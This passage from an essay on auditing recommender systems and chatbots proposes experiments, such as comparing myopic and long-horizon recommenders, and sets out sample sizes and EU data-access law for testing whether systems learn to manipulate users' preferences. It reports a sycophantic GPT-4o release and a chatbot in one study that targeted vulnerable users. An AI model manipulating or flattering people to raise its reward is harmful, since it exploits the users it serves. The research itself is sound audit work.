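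Direct tests provide much weaker evidence about how language models affect people. Williams and colleagues' experiment used simulated users. Hackenburg and Velez studied real people but paid them to talk to the models, and Velez's participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached ordinary users, but only for a few days, and OpenAI's accounts include no measurements of how it affected them.

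Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that chatbots' success at persuasion in studies has not led to visible persuasion outside them. This absence is hard to interpret, since successful covert persuasion would be difficult to see. But the tenfold difference within Velez's sample supports the general point that a test of ability can be a poor guide to influence. Such tests leave out, among other things, how often people see a message in ordinary use, which feeds have recorded for years.

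Eight weeks is also short, and platforms have records covering much longer periods. If a system's influence builds up slowly, those records are currently among the few places to look for it.

The number of people studied matters most when harm is concentrated in a few of them. If 2% of people were vulnerable, an experiment with 3,000 participants in two equal groups would include about 30 vulnerable people in each group. Even if the researchers could identify them, the effect on them would have to be at least 0.7 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaged over all participants, an effect that large would be 0.014 standard deviations, less than the standard error in Velez's experiment. A platform with 10 million users would have 200,000 vulnerable people. Only deployment on that scale can also show how the rest of society reacts, as the Polish party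 said it had reacted to Facebook's ranking.

This advantage won't last forever. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, so chatbot developers are building up comparable records. Until those records cover several years, feeds remain the better source of evidence on how people respond to long exposure to a personalised system. But feed data is poor evidence of what a language model has learned to do to its users, which developers can test by training one.

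## Which audit data would tell the most

Only the company that owns a feed can retrain its ranker under a different reward. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice, and none of the later experiments on real users has done so either. A platform could measure this by randomly assigning users to two versions of its recommender that differ only in how far ahead they optimize.

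The table ranks this test and five other kinds of data by how much each would add to the existing evidence. The horizon comparison comes first because it is the only one that tests for learned manipulation. Randomly approved loans come last because a few lenders have already made such loans.

| Rank and data | Open question | Result if the answer is yes | Result if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
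| 1. Horizon comparison | Do recommenders learn to change what people want because it pays? | The long-horizon copy's users end up with different tastes, which earn it more | Both copies' users end up with the same tastes |
| 2. Long holdouts for new users | Do recommenders change people from the day they join? | Tastes differ from those on a plain feed, increasingly so over time | Tastes stay alike |
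| 3. Logs of recommendation probabilities | Does one recommendation affect later choices? | People shown an item by chance choose differently afterwards | They choose as they would have anyway |
| 4. Dated changes of objective, with welfare measures | Do companies keep changes that raise a metric without helping users? | Gains in the metric bring no gains in welfare | The two rise together |
| 5. Retraining histories | Do errors build up when a model retrains on its own logs? | Each version is further from a model trained on random data | The gap stays level or shrinks |
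| 6. Randomly approved loans | Do errors about refused applicants build up in the same way? | The errors grow with each retraining | They stay level or shrink |

### Two copies of one recommender

Both copies would start from the same trained model and choose from the same items. One, the myopic copy, would learn only from the immediate reaction to each recommendation. The other would also count later reactions, but give them less weight. With a discount factor of 0.98 a day, for example, a click 50 days away would get about 36% of the weight of a click today. Each copy would learn only from the records of its own group of users. Engineers would have to leave both copies alone during the test, so that their tuning didn't lengthen the myopic copy's horizon. A third group would get a feed with no personalisation, to show how tastes change without either copy.

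After six months, when most people should have adapted, everyone would get the same neutral feed for a few weeks, as in Google's study of ad blindness. The feed's items should come from sources nobody in the test has seen on the platform, so that discovering a channel isn't mistaken for a change in taste. Researchers would compare what each group chose and ask people what they wanted to see. To measure predictability, they would fit the same kind of model to an equal number of choices from each group, then check how well it predicted that group's remaining choices.

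| Hypothesis | Choices on the neutral feed | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| The long-horizon copy is only better at finding what people already want | The same in both copies' groups | The same |
| Both copies cause drift without planning | Alike in both copies' groups, but different from the unpersonalised group | Changes equally, if at all |
| The long-horizon copy has learned to change preferences | Different, in a direction that earns it more reward | May go either way |
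| Russell's version, in which it makes people predictable | Different, in a direction that earns it more reward | Higher in the long-horizon group |

To test whether the new tastes increase reward, the platform would finish by giving both groups a fresh recommender based only on their choices on the neutral feed. If the long-horizon group now brings in more reward, its change in tastes raised the reward, but this could still be a lucky side effect of looking ahead. To check, the platform could run another copy of the long-horizon recommender that counts the later clicks a model predicts from each user's original tastes, the remedy Everitt and colleagues proposed. If that copy looks equally far ahead but shifts tastes less, the reward for changing people was probably responsible.

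The platform should first try the long-horizon copy on simulated users who are easy to influence, and go ahead only if the copy learns to influence them, so that a null result would be informative.

The test would lose the platform little business. If the unpersonalised feed cut use by 20% for 0.1% of users, total use would fall by 0.02%. Building and running the separate copies would probably cost more. The long-horizon copy might harm users in the way the researchers suspect, which limits how the test can ethically be run. The researchers should include only adults who consent, keep gambling and self-harm content out of both copies, and let an outside board stop the test. The test would be easier to justify on a platform that already uses a long horizon, because it would take some users off the long-horizon system.

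Outside researchers could attempt a weaker version with a browser extension. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rankers in that experiment could use each participant's history and add, remove or reorder posts. In principle, a team could train two such rankers with different time horizons. But each would have only half a second to respond and would mostly rearrange a couple of hundred posts that the platform had already selected. Each would also learn from about 1,500 people, which is probably too few for it to discover a strategy that takes weeks to work.

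### How many people the tests need

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An effect of 0.12, like the shift in attitudes when people switched X's algorithm on, needs about 1,090 people per group. An effect of 0.03, close to the average in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, needs about 17,400.

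Comparing people with their earlier answers reduces these sample sizes. If earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, researchers can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, 17,400 falls to about 6,300. Stray and colleagues had a survey from before the experiment, which helps explain how they could detect an average effect of 0.027 with 9,386 people.

People also drop out. In the same experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 (22%) responded to the last survey. At that rate, researchers would need about 160,000 installations to finish with 17,400 people in each of two groups. Most outsiders can't recruit that many people, though a platform easily can.

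Predictability needs a separate sample-size calculation. To detect a rise in correct predictions from 70% to 71%, researchers would need about 32,600 independent choices per group. One person can make many choices, but they aren't independent because they resemble one another. If everyone made 50 choices and the correlation between one person's results was 0.05, about 2,250 people per group would be enough.

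Adding users doesn't reduce the error caused by chance differences between copies of a system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that the same learning method could cooperate in one run and defect in another. Suppose the effects of equally far-sighted copies vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one copy per horizon, the standard error can't fall below 0.028, however many people take part, so an effect of 0.03 couldn't be distinguished from chance. Such an experiment could show that the two copies differ, but not that the horizon was the reason. With ten copies and at least 58,000 people per horizon, an effect of 0.03 becomes detectable.

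### Holdouts, logs and launches

For a long holdout, a platform might put a random 1% of new adult accounts on an unpersonalised feed for at least a year. The accounts have to be new because a recommender's effects on long-standing users may persist after the platform turns it off. This design can detect a preference shift that builds up too slowly for the horizon comparison to detect.

The main difficulty is that people in the holdout may leave because their plain feed is duller. Suppose 50% of the personalised group are still active after a year, but only 40% of the holdout. If everyone who would stay on the plain feed would also stay on the personalised one, then a fifth of the remaining personalised group would have left the plain feed, but nobody can tell which fifth. A cautious analyst calculates the effect once without the highest-scoring fifth and once without the lowest-scoring fifth,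 and reports both results. For attitudes that follow a bell curve, this moves the estimate by 0.35 standard deviations in either direction, far more than the effect found on X. Even if 50% and 49% stayed, the estimate could move by about 0.05. The company would therefore have to keep surveying people who leave, which is likely to be the largest cost.

Europeans can already choose a feed without profiling on the largest platforms, but people who choose it differ from people who don't. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling while this option is on. This protects users but makes it hard to use clicks to track how their tastes change. Researchers would have to rely on surveys and a shared test feed, with people's consent.

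Logs of recommendation probabilities are easier to collect. A recommender that chooses partly at random computes the chance of showing each item, which the company can save. Researchers can then estimate how another ranker would have done by reweighting the records. If the current ranker shows a political clip with probability 0.1 and a proposed one would show it with probability 0.5, each recorded showing counts five times. Researchers could also use these logs to test a question the click example left open, whether a post from the other side makes people click more on their own side's posts, and by enough that provoking them increases total clicks.

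However, the weights multiply over a sequence. For ten such recommendations, the weight is 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, so one person's record could outweigh everybody else's. The logs are therefore good for studying what happens soon after a recommendation, but not the effects of months of exposure. They are also no use if the ranker always shows the item with the highest score, because everything else then has a probability of zero. The company would have to fill a few places at random, which would lose it some clicks. The ethical limit is privacy, since a list of what someone saw and clicked can reveal their politics or health.

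Dated records of objectives would help test for proxy gaming by companies. For every change it tried, including those it rejected, a company would record the date, the old and new objectives, and the effects on its metric and on a welfare survey not used in training or in the decision. It should measure both effects again on fresh groups, because a change that does well in one test has often done so partly by chance. About 85 changes would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 between gains in the metric and gains in welfare. But if each welfare effect is around 0.03 standard deviations and each test has its own control group, that would take almost 3 million survey answers. A company that asks so many people about their well-being also takes on a duty to act on any harm it finds, and the risk of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look.

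Part of such a record is already public. In the EU, large platforms publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of them. But a yearly document is too coarse to connect a change in users' lives with a particular change in a ranker, and the companies write the risk assessments themselves.

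Meta's settlement over harm to young users may provide a change with a clearer date. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the company agreed to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, subject to court approval. The British government expects similar protections to follow. If they start later in Britain, researchers could compare teenagers in the two countries during the gap. If use fell and well-being rose, that would be evidence that time spent had been a bad proxy for these users' well-being. It would not show how the ranker was trained. Boutopoulou also doubts that independent researchers will have the data to check whether the measures work.

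### Retraining histories and random loans

A retraining history would contain each version of a model, the data used to train it and the candidate models that engineers rejected. To test for distorted data, the company would train a second model at each retraining on a small random sample of recommendations and compare the two models' predictions. It could also check whether the candidates it kept were the ones that had shifted users' tastes most, which would be evidence for organisation-level manipulation. The records could also help predict preference shifts. Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful about their method for doing this when the past records come from many different recommenders.

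Storage and extra training are the main costs. The ethical difficulty is that old training data include records of people who have since closed their accounts or asked the company to erase their data. A company could keep the old models and delete those people's records, but then it could not repeat the training exactly.

Credit scoring needs a comparison over several rounds. A lender would approve a small random share of the applicants it normally refuses, then maintain two scores, one trained with data from these loans and one without. If there is a self-reinforcing feedback loop, the second score's errors about refused applicants should grow with each round. Monedo's random loans provide only one measurement of the gap between two such scores.

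If the default rate is 30%, about 2,000 random loans would measure it to within 2 percentage points. If each repaid loan earns $40 and each default costs $250, the lender would lose about $94,000 per round. The borrowers could lose more, because a default damages their credit record and may bring in debt collectors. The lender should keep the loans small, exclude applicants who clearly can't repay, and perhaps keep defaults on these loans off people's credit files.

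### What the law opens

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers the widest legal route to this data. Under Article 40, academics approved by a national regulator, known as vetted researchers, can get non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks". A service counts as very large if at least 10% of the EU's population use it each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists effects on elections, public health and mental well-being among those risks. He also notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so researchers may eventually be able to request a chatbot's records too.

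*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* gives examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, results of A/B tests, and changelogs for moderation systems. Logs of recommendation probabilities and results of past holdouts seem to qualify too. But a company can ask the regulator to amend a request if the data don't exist, and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act doesn't let researchers order an experiment.

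National regulators had received 49 data access applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had still approved none as of mid-September. She also called the catalogues in which companies describe their data underdeveloped and superficial. It is hard for researchers to request a retraining history if they don't know what data the company keeps.

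In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's unsuccessful application for TikTok data on paid political content. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms, rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of seven conditions. The team hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority, and they hadn't sufficiently justified the data and periods they wanted. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

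The Commission has begun to enforce the law on access to public data, such as posts and like counts. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 it accepted a plan that gives X six months to provide eligible researchers with free access. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta and TikTok face similar accusations, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Public data help researchers audit what feeds contain, but none of the six items in the ranking is public data.

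Lenders come under a different law, the EU's AI Act, which treats AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act also requires training data to be sufficiently representative. A regulator could reasonably ask whether records of approved borrowers alone meet that standard, but the Act doesn't require lenders to approve anyone at random or to share their logs with academics.

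In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons, such as "too many recent applications for credit", or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. These reasons help people correct errors and reveal something about what the score uses. They can't show whether the applicant would have repaid, and borrowers may also use them to game the score.

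None of these laws can be used to obtain the horizon comparison, randomly approved loans, or a new-user holdout that the company hasn't already run. Welfare measures and old model versions are available only if a company has kept them and a regulator accepts that they are relevant to a systemic risk. Regulators have somewhat more power than researchers because they can make the largest platforms explain their algorithms. Peers notes that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, which could perhaps include an experiment if the company offered one.

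### Reading the published ranking code

X's published code shows some things that no outside experiment can. For example, the ranking formula contains no term for what the user will want next month.

Published code is useful evidence about the ranker's immediate objective, but the whole system's time horizon also depends on how staff choose the weights. If they try twenty sets of weights and keep the one that most increases activity over six months, the code will contain only that set, without the test results or any surveys. Two companies could publish identical code even if one chose its weights to satisfy users and the other chose them to form habits.

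Code also can't show how users responded. To learn how X's ranker affects someone, a researcher needs the posts available at the time, that person's history and the trained model running that day. A changelog with dates and test results would therefore add more evidence than another release of code.

### Privacy, trade secrets and consent

TikTok has argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Viewing histories are easy to trace to individuals even without names, so the risk to users is real. The Commission's regulation partly answers the objection by treating a regulator's request under Article 40 as a legal obligation, which gives the company a basis under the GDPR for sharing the data. Regulators can also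 require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data never leave. Weller added that the platforms that call researchers careless also sell data to paying customers. The horizon comparison would need less disclosure than most studies, since the company could release only group results, with an auditor checking the calculations.

Companies also say that their rankers are trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial interests can change how researchers get access but aren't grounds for automatic refusal. Most of the tests in the ranking don't require anybody to publish the model. Secrecy also has some public benefit, because it limits the kind of gaming seen in the Nairobi phone experiment. But secure access means that other scientists can't easily check the results. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent research teams from sharing the data, and suggest that such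 work may need new forms of peer review.

Consent is the hardest of the three. Platforms run thousands of tests without asking users for specific consent, but a horizon comparison should require it because the test is designed to find out whether a system manipulates people. Yet participants who know the exact purpose may behave differently, as listeners did when Cen and colleagues told them what a music player would learn from. The usual compromise is to tell people that their feed may change in ways that could affect their interests, let them leave at any time, and explain the details afterwards. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge asked for consent, paid its participants and planned to debrief them.

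People who volunteer for an experiment aren't typical users. People who are lonely or easily led may be less likely to sign up, and an ethics board may insist on excluding them. If a ranker had learned to target such people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did, a properly run experiment could miss most of the harm. The company could look for the same pattern in its ordinary logs without exposing anyone to a new risk, but it would have no random assignment to show what caused the pattern.
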